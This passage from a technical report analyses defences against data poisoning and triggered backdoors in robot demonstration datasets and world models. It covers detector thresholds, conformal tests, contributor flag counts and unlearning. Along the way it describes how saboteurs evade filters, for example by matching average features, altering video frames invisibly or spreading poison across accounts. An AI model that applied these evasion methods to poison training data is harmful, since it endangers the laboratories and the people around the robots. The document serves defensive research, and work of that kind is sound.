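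If the loss stays proportional to δ, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can do only a tenth of the damage reported for 10%. Triggered backdoors don't follow this pattern, since poisoning about 1% of the data can be enough to install one.

### Matching averages is not matching behaviour

A small ε doesn't make V small, because the bound applies to the average over all the attacker's trajectories, and any single trajectory can be far from the expert's. Suppose the only feature is the height at which the arm carries the brick, and honest operators always use 10 cm. A saboteur who uses 5 cm in half of his recordings and 15 cm in the other half has the same average, so ε can be zero. But none of his recordings matches an honest one, so V is 1.

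An attack can also differ from expert behaviour in order and timing. Suppose honest operators move quickly across the table and slow down near the square. The saboteur follows the same path in the same time, but he starts slowly and slams the brick down at the end. His average speed matches theirs, but a network that predicts speed from position would still have unusually high error on every one of his recordings. Sequence models such as the autoencoder in Alipanah's detection experiment may therefore detect an attack that matches the expert's averages.

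Conversely, a small V does guarantee that average features are close, because they can differ by at most V times the largest possible feature difference between two trajectories. Making V small is therefore much harder for an attacker than satisfying a bound on averages.

A saboteur who knows that the detector checks timing can imitate the honest operators' timing too, but each extra property he has to match limits the harm he can do. The defender gains most by checking properties that matter to the task, such as the brick's speed at release, because having to match an irrelevant property, such as the colour of the operators' sleeves, would hardly limit the saboteur.

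### Testing the dataset as a whole

Small differences that are invisible in single trajectories can add up over a dataset. Suppose δ is 10% and the poisoned recordings are on average half a standard deviation faster than honest ones. If speeds are normally distributed, V for this feature is about 0.20. A speed threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only 13% of the poisoned recordings, and ranking recordings by speed would give an AUC of 0.64.

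The average speed over the whole dataset moves by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations. With n independent recordings, the average has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so a large enough dataset will reveal the shift. A one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding the shift needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.05)² ≈ 2,500 trajectories,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. At a contamination rate of 2%, the shift is only 0.01 standard deviations, and the test needs about 62,000.

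These figures assume that the defender knows the honest average exactly. If the defender has to estimate it from a clean reference set, the 10% case requires about 5,000 clean trajectories and 5,000 unlabelled ones. With fewer than about 2,500 clean trajectories, the estimate is too uncertain for any amount of unlabelled data to be enough. The laboratory's 20 clean recordings would be far too few.

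The figures also apply only if the defender has decided in advance to test speed. If the defender instead tests 100 features and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the number of trajectories needed rises from about 2,500 to about 6,800.

Differences between operators can be a bigger obstacle than the size of the dataset. Suppose honest operators' typical speeds vary by 0.3 standard deviations. The average over a dozen operators who each record the same number of demonstrations then varies by about 0.09 depending on who took part, which is more than the 0.05 shift caused by the poison. Collecting more recordings from the same dozen people doesn't reduce this variation.

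A laboratory that knows who supplied each recording can test each contributor separately. If all of a saboteur's recordings are shifted by half a standard deviation, the same test needs only about 25 of them, because honest recordings no longer dilute the shift. But with the same variation between operators, about one honest operator in 20 would also be at least half a standard deviation faster than average.

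A whole-dataset test can show that the data has shifted, but not which trajectories are responsible. In the 10% example, the defender might be nearly certain that the dataset contains poison but unable to remove most of it without discarding many clean recordings. The best response may be to stop using the dataset or to collect part of it again.

The test is also somewhat circular for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the demonstrations only to calculate average features. A laboratory that knew the honest averages exactly could give them to the algorithm and ignore the demonstrations. The test is most useful when the laboratory knows some of the averages from elsewhere, such as how long the task normally takes, but needs the dataset for the rest.

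### Attackers who anticipate the filter

The clearest evidence on attackers who plan for a detector comes from ordinary supervised learning. Koh and colleagues tested attacks on linear classifiers protected by one of five filters. One filter removed examples far from their class average, and another measured that distance only along the line between the two class averages. The other three removed examples that were far from their neighbours, poorly fitted by a trained model, or outside the main directions of variation in the data.

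Each filter removed 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison. The attacks still raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender used. Older attacks, which didn't take filters into account, were ineffective against the same defences.

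Koh and colleagues also found that poisoned examples don't necessarily have a high loss under the model trained on them, so a filter based on loss can miss them. Likelihood scores have the same weakness when a policy has learned the poison. Stronger regularisation, which keeps a model's parameters small, can make the attack more damaging even though it reduces the influence of any single example. This is because the model becomes less able to fit a few poisoned examples without changing its predictions elsewhere.

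The filters did work on one dataset, where the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The attack that Koh and colleagues tried there hardly changed the error. Earlier work had shown that two of the filters, used together, guarantee little damage on this dataset at low contamination rates. A filter can protect the model without finding the poison if it forces the attacker to stay so close to the clean data that the remaining poison does little harm. This works best when the classes are far apart.

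The attackers of linear classifiers had advantages that someone contributing robot recordings would lack. They knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Their poisoned emails were lists of word counts, which didn't have to make sense to a person, whereas a robot recording has to obey physics and may have to look reasonable to somebody watching it.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) studied poisoned data that looks reasonable. They made barely visible changes to training images and left the labels correct, so that a network trained on the images would misclassify one chosen test image. Accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary performance test wouldn't reveal the attack.

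They then tried to remove the poison by outlier filtering, with 4% of the training images poisoned in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The counts below are averages over six runs, with the results of random removal in brackets. These counts are consistent with a filter that searched a single class of 5,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned.

| Share removed | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
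|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 (200) | 252 (300) | 12% | 8% |
| 20% | 467 (400) | 533 (600) | 23% | 18% |

The filter did only slightly better than chance. The gap between the detection and false alarm rates reached about six percentage points, so V is at least about 0.06. It could be much higher, because one filter's poor result doesn't set an upper limit on V. The test was also hard for any method that looks for outliers, since 40% of the class was poisoned. Many of the paper's other experiments poisoned only 1% of the dataset, which would be 10% of one class.

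*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* later reported that the poisoned images that matter most do stand apart in the gradients they produce during training. Dropping examples with isolated gradients greatly reduced the success of several attacks, including this one. However, the paper tested the defence mainly on existing attacks, and an attacker could design a new one to evade it. Koh and colleagues warn that defences tested only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security.

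Another defence, differentially private training, adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of every example instead of looking for outliers. Geiping and colleagues found that it could reduce the attack's success below 15%, but only when ordinary accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. They also found that an attacker who knew the noise level could recover some of the lost effectiveness.

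Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on robot demonstrations, where the attacker plans around a trajectory detector and a policy is then trained on the demonstrations the detector keeps. Camera frames have as much room for invisible changes as photographs do. Joint positions and motor commands have less, because they contain far fewer numbers and must agree with what the camera shows.

### Harm that appears only after later processing

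In the attacks described so far, the harm comes from training directly on the poisoned data. In the world-model attack that Rathbun and colleagues described in June 2026, it comes only from data generated later. The attack changes only the video frames, so V is zero for a detector that reads the robot's movements.

Rathbun and colleagues tested this with Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model that generates video from existing frames and a written instruction. The instructions asked for safe actions, but each scene also contained an object the robot could misuse, such as a fork that shouldn't go into the microwave with a plate. The table shows how often the robot misused the object in the generated videos, averaged over nine objects with 20 videos each.

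| Camera position | Altered frames, vague instruction | Altered frames, specific instruction | Unaltered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Slightly different | 42% | 26% | 1% |

The attack's success rate varied widely between objects. With the unfamiliar camera position and a vague instruction, it succeeded in every video for a gun but in only 5% for a bottle of oil. A saboteur who supplies the recordings can choose the camera position, and a slightly unusual one would look like ordinary variation between operators.

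Rathbun and colleagues haven't yet produced a dangerous robot arm with this attack. The generated videos still contained too many errors, such as objects appearing out of nowhere, so they didn't train a policy on them. But they completed the whole process in a simple simulated navigation task, where a policy learned by trial and error inside a different world model. After they altered 5% of the starting states, the policy performed normally without the trigger and usually failed with it. The attacker needs full access to the world model, which is plausible if the laboratory uses a public one.

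Generating new data can't increase V. If the generated recordings differ from those that clean frames would have produced, an ideal detector could have found a difference in the original frames. But the difference in the original frames consists of tiny changes to pixel values, whereas a person watching the generated video can see the robot put a fork on the plate. A laboratory that uses a world model should therefore screen the model's output as well as the recordings it buys. Rathbun and colleagues found that existing safeguards, used without changes, were unreliable or completely ineffective for this.

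## Choosing a threshold and acting on flagged trajectories

Once every recording has an anomaly score, the laboratory must choose a threshold for flagging recordings and decide what to do with the flagged ones. These choices affect each other, because the time spent watching a suspicious recording is a much smaller loss than throwing away a good one.

### One detector at three thresholds

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 recordings with 20 poisoned, the detector's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for honest recordings and 2 for poisoned ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. This is a good detector, with an AUC of 0.92. The table gives average counts.

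| Threshold | False alarms | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Precision | Contamination rate of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 155 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1.645 | 49 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 21% | 0.8% |
| 2.326 | 10 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 43% | 1.3% |

Precision is low because honest recordings outnumber poisoned ones by 49 to 1. At a threshold of 1.645, the detector flags 64% of poisoned recordings and 5% of honest ones, so a poisoned recording is about 13 times as likely to be flagged. Among flagged recordings, the ratio of poisoned to honest is therefore about 13 to 49, or roughly one poisoned recording in every five. Reaching 90% precision would require a threshold of about 3.7, at which the laboratory would catch, on average, less than one of the 20 poisoned recordings.

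If a more careful saboteur lowers the mean of the poisoned scores to 0.5, the threshold of 1.645 still produces 49 false alarms but catches only about 2.5 attacks, and precision falls to 5%. The kept data is 1.8% poisoned, barely better than before filtering. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, because the total variation distance between the two score distributions is only about 0.20.

### What each error costs

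Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. A recording with score x is poisoned with a probability proportional to δ·p_bad(x) and honest with a probability proportional to (1 − δ)·p_honest(x), where p_bad and p_honest are the densities of the two score distributions. Leaving it in the dataset costs C_M if it is poisoned, and flagging it costs C_F if it is honest. Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when δ·p_bad(x)·C_M is greater than (1 − δ)·p_honest(x)·C_F, or

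p_bad(x) / p_honest(x) > (1 − δ)/δ · C_F/C_M.

The left side is the likelihood ratio. For normal scores with means 0 and μ and a standard deviation of 1, it equals exp(μx − μ²/2), so the best threshold is

t = μ/2 + (1/μ) · log[(1 − δ)/δ · C_F/C_M].

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the right side of the inequality is 49/50, or 0.98. With μ = 2, the threshold is 0.99, almost the same as in the first row of the table above. A laboratory that chose 1.645 because a 5% false alarm rate is customary would be acting as if a miss were only about 13 times as bad.

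The rule depends on δ, which the laboratory doesn't know. This table shows the results when the true rate is 2% and the laboratory guesses a different value. Losses are in units of one false alarm, and flagging nothing would give a loss of 1,000.

| Guess at δ | Threshold | False alarms | Attacks missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.15 | 15 | 11.2 | 575 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 158 | 3.1 | 314 |
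| 10% | 0.14 | 434 | 0.6 | 466 |

Even a guess for δ ten times too low leaves the laboratory better off than doing nothing. But the formula divides the logarithm by μ, so a wrong guess matters more when the attack is harder to detect. With μ = 0.5, the correct δ gives a threshold of 0.21 and a total cost of 794. A guess of 0.2% gives a threshold of 4.85, which flags almost no trajectories, and a guess of 10% gives −3.18, which flags almost all of them.

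The rule also assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful. Losing one of the few recordings that show a recovery does more harm than losing one of 900 ordinary runs, so a laboratory may want a higher threshold for recordings of rare situations, although a saboteur can exploit this by poisoning recordings of those situations.

### The poison that remains

For a triggered backdoor, the harm from a missed attack isn't constant either. The policy learns from the recordings the laboratory keeps, so the damage depends on how much poison remains in them. At a threshold of 1.645, the detector catches 64% of the attacks, but about 0.8% of the kept data is still poisoned. That is close to the roughly 1% at which the robot backdoors described earlier still worked.

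If three poisoned recordings are enough to install a backdoor, the laboratory can miss no more than two of the 20, and missing seven is about as bad as missing all of them. In the example, the chance of missing two or fewer is 1% at a threshold of 1.645 and 36% at 1.0. Raising that chance to 95% requires lowering the threshold to 0.27, which flags about 384 honest recordings.

Detecting and removing most of the poisoned trajectories can still leave a backdoor fully intact. In an experiment with image classifiers, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, put a small white pattern on 500 training images, 1% of the dataset, and gave them all the same label. They then removed some of these images and trained a new network from scratch. Removing less than 80% of them didn't improve accuracy on images with the pattern at all, so a little over 100 poisoned images,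 about 0.2% of the dataset, were enough to keep the backdoor working. Robot policies may need more poisoned examples.

### Setting a threshold without labels

The cost rule needs the distribution of poisoned scores, which a defender rarely has. Simpler rules use only the scores of the mixed dataset.

The crudest rule is to remove a fixed share of trajectories, such as the 5% with the highest anomaly scores. This always removes 50 of 1,000 trajectories, even if none are poisoned. Paudice and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier defence that takes the share of poisoned data as an input, because a wrong estimate hurts performance, especially when there is no attack.

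Another rule flags scores more than k standard deviations above the mean. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, traces this rule to Walter Shewhart's work of 1930. It adapts to the data, but the poison contributes to both the mean and the standard deviation. If a share δ of the recordings all have the same very high score, their distance from the mean can't exceed

√((1 − δ)/δ)

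standard deviations, however high that score is. The limit is 7 at a contamination rate of 2% but only 3 at 10%. A rule of three standard deviations could then never flag such poison. This is the masking effect again, now in the threshold instead of the score.

Extreme scores affect the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) much less than the mean and standard deviation. Replacing a tenth of the scores with huge ones moves the median and the MAD only slightly. The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median, and for normal data, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation.

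Extreme-value methods model only the upper tail. The usual version, peaks over threshold, takes the N scores above a provisional level u, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it, and extrapolates to the score that a recording should exceed with a small probability q:

t = u + (σ/ξ) · [(N/(nq))^ξ − 1]

Here n is the number of recordings, and σ and ξ are the fitted scale and shape. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential and the formula becomes u + σ·log(N/(nq)). *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) sets u at the 98th percentile and q between 0.001 and 0.00001, as recommended in earlier work on data streams. If u is too high, too few scores exceed it for a reliable fit, and if it is too low, the fit includes ordinary scores. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling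 of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes this trade-off.

For demonstrations, the larger problem is that the tail can include scores from poisoned recordings. With 1,000 recordings, the top 2% is 20 scores. In the example with 20 poisoned recordings at a mean of 2, about eight of them fall in that top 2%, so the method's estimate of how high normal scores can go is based partly on poisoned data.

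The next table compares these rules on three datasets of 1,000 recordings: one with no poison, the original example, and one with 100 conspicuous poisoned recordings with a mean score of 6. The last row assumes an exponential tail with q = 0.001.

| Rule | No poison: honest recordings flagged | 20 poisoned, mean 2: attacks caught | 100 poisoned, mean 6: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 50 | 12 | 50 |
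| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 1 | 2.5 | 22 |
| Median plus 3 scaled MADs | 1 | 2.8 | 99 |
| Peaks over threshold | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the last column, the poison raises the mean-based threshold from 3.0 to 6.8, but the median-based one only to 3.6. Peaks over threshold does worst because the tail it fits is entirely poisoned. It is better suited to a stream that was clean during calibration than to a dataset that may have contained poison from the start.

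The median rule's factor of 1.4826 and cutoff of three deviations are based on roughly normal scores, but reconstruction errors can't be negative and often have a long upper tail. If the scores of honest trajectories followed an exponential distribution, median plus three scaled MADs would flag 5.9% of them instead of the intended 0.1%, or 58 of 980. Taking logarithms of the scores first may help, but the result is worth checking on clean recordings.

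### Conformal p-values

A clean reference set allows a threshold with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to use one for outlier detection. The defender trains the detector on some clean recordings, keeps n others aside as references, and calculates for each new recording

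p = (1 + number of references that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the new recording is not poisoned and comes from the same source as the references, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that p is at most 0.05 is at most 5%. This limit on false alarms holds even for a bad detector, though a bad detector catches fewer attacks.

With n clean reference recordings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 99 references, no recording can get a value below 0.01, however abnormal it is. With the laboratory's 20 clean recordings, the minimum is 0.048.

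The laboratory is testing 1,000 recordings at once. If it flags every recording with p ≤ 0.01, it will flag about 10 honest ones on average, along with six or seven of the 20 poisoned ones in the original example. It might prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged recordings that are honest. For a desired rate α, the standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of m recordings, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the k recordings with the smallest p-values.

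With α = 10% and m = 1,000, a p-value of 0.01 passes only if k is at least 100, so at least 100 recordings must outscore every reference before the procedure flags any. In the example, only about 16 do on average, so the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb that this approach needs n ≈ m/(αk) references, where k is the number of outliers the procedure could detect if it knew the honest distribution exactly. If all 20 poisoned recordings stood out clearly, about 500 references would be enough. In the example, the procedure would catch less than one attack at a false discovery rate of 10% even if it knew that distribution exactly, so k is about 1 and the laboratory would need about 10,000 references for 1,000 recordings. Controlling false discoveries this strictly makes little sense when a miss is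 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets. Bates and colleagues point out that a practitioner has just one set, which may give a higher false alarm rate than the average. With 99 references, flagging trajectories with p = 0.01 gives an average false alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rate is above 2% for about one reference set in seven. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds with high probability for the set at hand, though using them can reduce the number of outliers detected.

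All the p-values depend on the same references, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as the main difficulty in testing many points together. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average, but other ways of combining the p-values can fail. Fisher's method, for example, adds up their logarithms to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples and three times as many test points as references, a Fisher test designed for a 5% error rate raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. A laboratory that wants to test a whole batch at once has to correct for this.

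#### References that aren't clean or aren't typical

Some of the references may be poisoned too. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes the test too cautious. For example, if two of the 99 references are poisoned and have very high scores, a new recording that outscores all the honest ones but neither poisoned one gets a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.01. They observed this effect, another kind of masking, on nine datasets.

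Deleting the highest-scoring references without inspecting them is unsafe because it also removes honest references with high scores. New honest recordings then look more unusual than they are, and false alarms rise above the target rate. Bashari and colleagues instead inspect a limited number of the highest-scoring references, for example 50, and remove only those that prove to be outliers. Their analysis covers outliers that tend to score high. If a saboteur's references scored lower than honest ones, they would increase false alarms instead.

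For the brick dataset, the bigger problem is probably a difference between the sources of the recordings. If the laboratory's own staff record the references, the guarantee covers new recordings by those staff, not the 1,000 recordings, which come from strangers with different habits and cameras. The laboratory would do better to verify a random sample of the pooled dataset and use that as its references, although it can't verify that an ordinary-looking recording contains no hidden trigger.

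### What to do with a flagged recording

Deleting all flagged recordings is simple and the natural choice if the laboratory has plenty of data. At a threshold of 1.0, it would remove 155 honest recordings and miss three or four poisoned ones. Down-weighting the flagged recordings loses less honest data but leaves a triggered backdoor in place unless the weight is zero.

When people review the flagged recordings, a false alarm takes a little of their time instead of losing a good recording, so a lower threshold is justified. The 172 recordings flagged at a threshold of 1.0 last 43 minutes in total. If watching a recording is a twentieth as bad as losing one, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cost rule gives a threshold of −0.51. The laboratory would then watch about 700 recordings, which takes just under three hours. Watching all 1,000 would take a little over four hours,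 so it may as well do that instead.

A reviewer won't recognise every attack, though. A dropped brick is easy to see, but a sticker on the table or a word in the instruction looks harmless. If the detector flags 13 attacks and reviewers recognise half of them, they will remove only six or seven. Reviewers will probably recognise more if they see the flagged recordings side by side, sorted by contributor, because a repeated detail is easier to notice than a single odd one.

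Counting flags per contributor can also catch poisoned recordings that the detector missed. Suppose 20 contributors sent 50 recordings each, and all 20 poisoned recordings came from one of them. At a threshold of 1.645, an honest contributor gets 2.5 flags on average, while the saboteur gets about 14. An honest contributor would almost never get that many by chance. Removing everything the saboteur sent discards 30 honest recordings along with all 20 poisoned ones, including the seven or so that scored below the threshold.

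An honest operator can have a similar count, though. If his style raises all of his scores by one standard deviation, he would get about 13 flags. A high count is therefore a reason to investigate, such as by asking the contributor for new recordings under supervision, but it isn't proof of sabotage. A saboteur can also spread his recordings over several accounts so that none has an unusually high count.

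#### Cutting out a segment

If the harm occurs in one short stretch of a trajectory, the laboratory may want to cut it out and keep the rest. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 30 of the 130 demonstrations taught an arm to release a cup in the wrong place, where it knocked over the target. The stretch in which the bad behaviour branched off from the good made up only 8.6% of the frames in those 30 demonstrations, so cutting it out could preserve most of their data.

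Not every bad demonstration has such a stretch. In another experiment, the bad demonstrations were mirror images that pushed an object towards a mirrored goal, so both the positions and the actions were unusual. Only 3.65% of the editable frames combined an unusual action with a familiar position, too few for a local repair.

Cutting out part of a recording can still leave harmful actions in the training targets. One of the policies in that study predicts 50 actions at a time, so the target for a frame just before the cut can include actions from the removed segment. The laboratory has to remove those actions from the targets too, and treat the two remaining pieces as separate recordings so the policy doesn't learn a sudden jump between them. If the laboratory suspects a trigger, it should still discard the whole recording.

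### When the poison turns up after training

If the laboratory discovers the saboteur only after training the policy, the straightforward response is to remove his recordings and retrain from scratch. If retraining is too expensive, the laboratory can try unlearning, which edits the trained policy to remove the influence of chosen data.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a real robot arm. They trained policies on all 130 cup demonstrations, then tried to remove the effect of the 30 bad ones. One edit, which they call redirection, trains the policy towards clean actions in the situations where the bad behaviour branches off. Gradient ascent instead makes the policy fit the bad demonstrations less well. The table gives successes in 20 trials for a small policy trained from scratch and a large pretrained one.

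| Treatment | Small policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the 30 bad demonstrations | 20 | 19 |
| Redirection | 18 | 17 |
| Further training on the 100 good demonstrations | 9 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent on the 30 bad demonstrations | 7 | 8 |
| None | 5 | 2 |

Redirection almost restored the success rate, but it didn't erase what the policy had learned from the recordings. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the policy still fitted the 30 bad demonstrations better than similar ones it had never seen. For the small policy, the AUC of this test was 1.000 both without treatment and after redirection, and 0.639 after retraining. At the branching point, redirection had closed only about a quarter of the gap between the untreated policy's actions and a retrained policy's.

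They also compared the edited small policies with 19 retrained policies, the fewest that allow a conformal p-value as low as 0.05. Every edited policy differed more from the retrained ones than the retrained ones did from each other.

For a defender, how well a policy performs in trials may matter more than whether it retains traces of the bad demonstrations, but a few trials can't show that the harmful behaviour has gone. The untreated large policy succeeded from two of the 20 starting positions, so a laboratory that tested only those two would have found nothing wrong. The bad demonstrations in this study also had no hidden trigger, and the researchers knew exactly which ones they were. Each policy's trials were run in a separate block, so conditions may have changed between policies.

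If a laboratory has found only part of the poison, retraining on the remaining data, which still contains poison, restores the backdoor. Goel and colleagues found one unlearning method that helped, selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the network weights that matter much more for the identified poison than for the other data. It removed the image backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but it lowered accuracy on other images by 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on the method, cutting the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

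These results probably don't carry over to a list of flagged trajectories. Goel and colleagues assumed that the identified examples were a random sample of the poison and contained no clean data. A detector finds the most extreme attacks, and at a threshold of 1.645 about four out of five flagged recordings are clean. The method would therefore mostly weaken what the policy learned from good demonstrations. In the robot study's comparison of 14 methods on a simulated task, only redirection helped, and selective synaptic dampening left the policy far worse than no treatment.

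Unlearning may not work even when all the poisoned data has been identified. *MUBox* (2025) tested this case on image classifiers and found that the result varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly found that unlearning could not completely clean a poisoned model. Retraining is the better choice when it is practical, as it usually is for a policy trained on 1,000 short recordings, provided the laboratory first searches the remaining data again.

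### Testing a threshold with planted attacks

A laboratory can check its threshold by planting its own poisoned recordings in the dataset at a realistic contamination rate. Someone who doesn't operate the detector makes these recordings, ideally knowing how it works. The laboratory then fits the detector to the whole mixture, so that any masking shows up, and counts how many planted recordings the detector catches. It removes all the planted recordings before training the real policy.

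One such test is imprecise. If the detector catches 13 of 20 planted recordings, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 41% to 85%. Even if it catches all 20, it could miss as many as 14% of such attacks. Repeating the test with different recordings narrows the range.

More repetitions don't help with attacks that nobody thought to plant. Suppose the planted recordings have a mean score of 2, and the laboratory sets the threshold at 0.72 to catch 90% of them, which also produces about 232 false alarms. The same threshold would catch 41% of the recordings from a real attack with a mean score of 0.5.

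*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning* shows how testing on planted faults can make a detector look better than it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues ranked demonstrations of a simulated task by how badly a policy fitted them. All of the top 60 were bad when the researchers had constructed the bad demonstrations themselves, but only 43% were when the bad demonstrations were ordinary recordings by less skilled operators.

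A laboratory therefore learns more by planting attacks of several strengths, from blatant to barely harmful, and training a policy each time on the trajectories the detector does not flag. This shows how harmful an attack of each tested kind can be before the detector catches it. If a planted attack escapes detection and still changes the policy, the threshold is too high or the score is inadequate. Catching a planted attack, however, is little evidence that the detector would catch a saboteur who used a different method.
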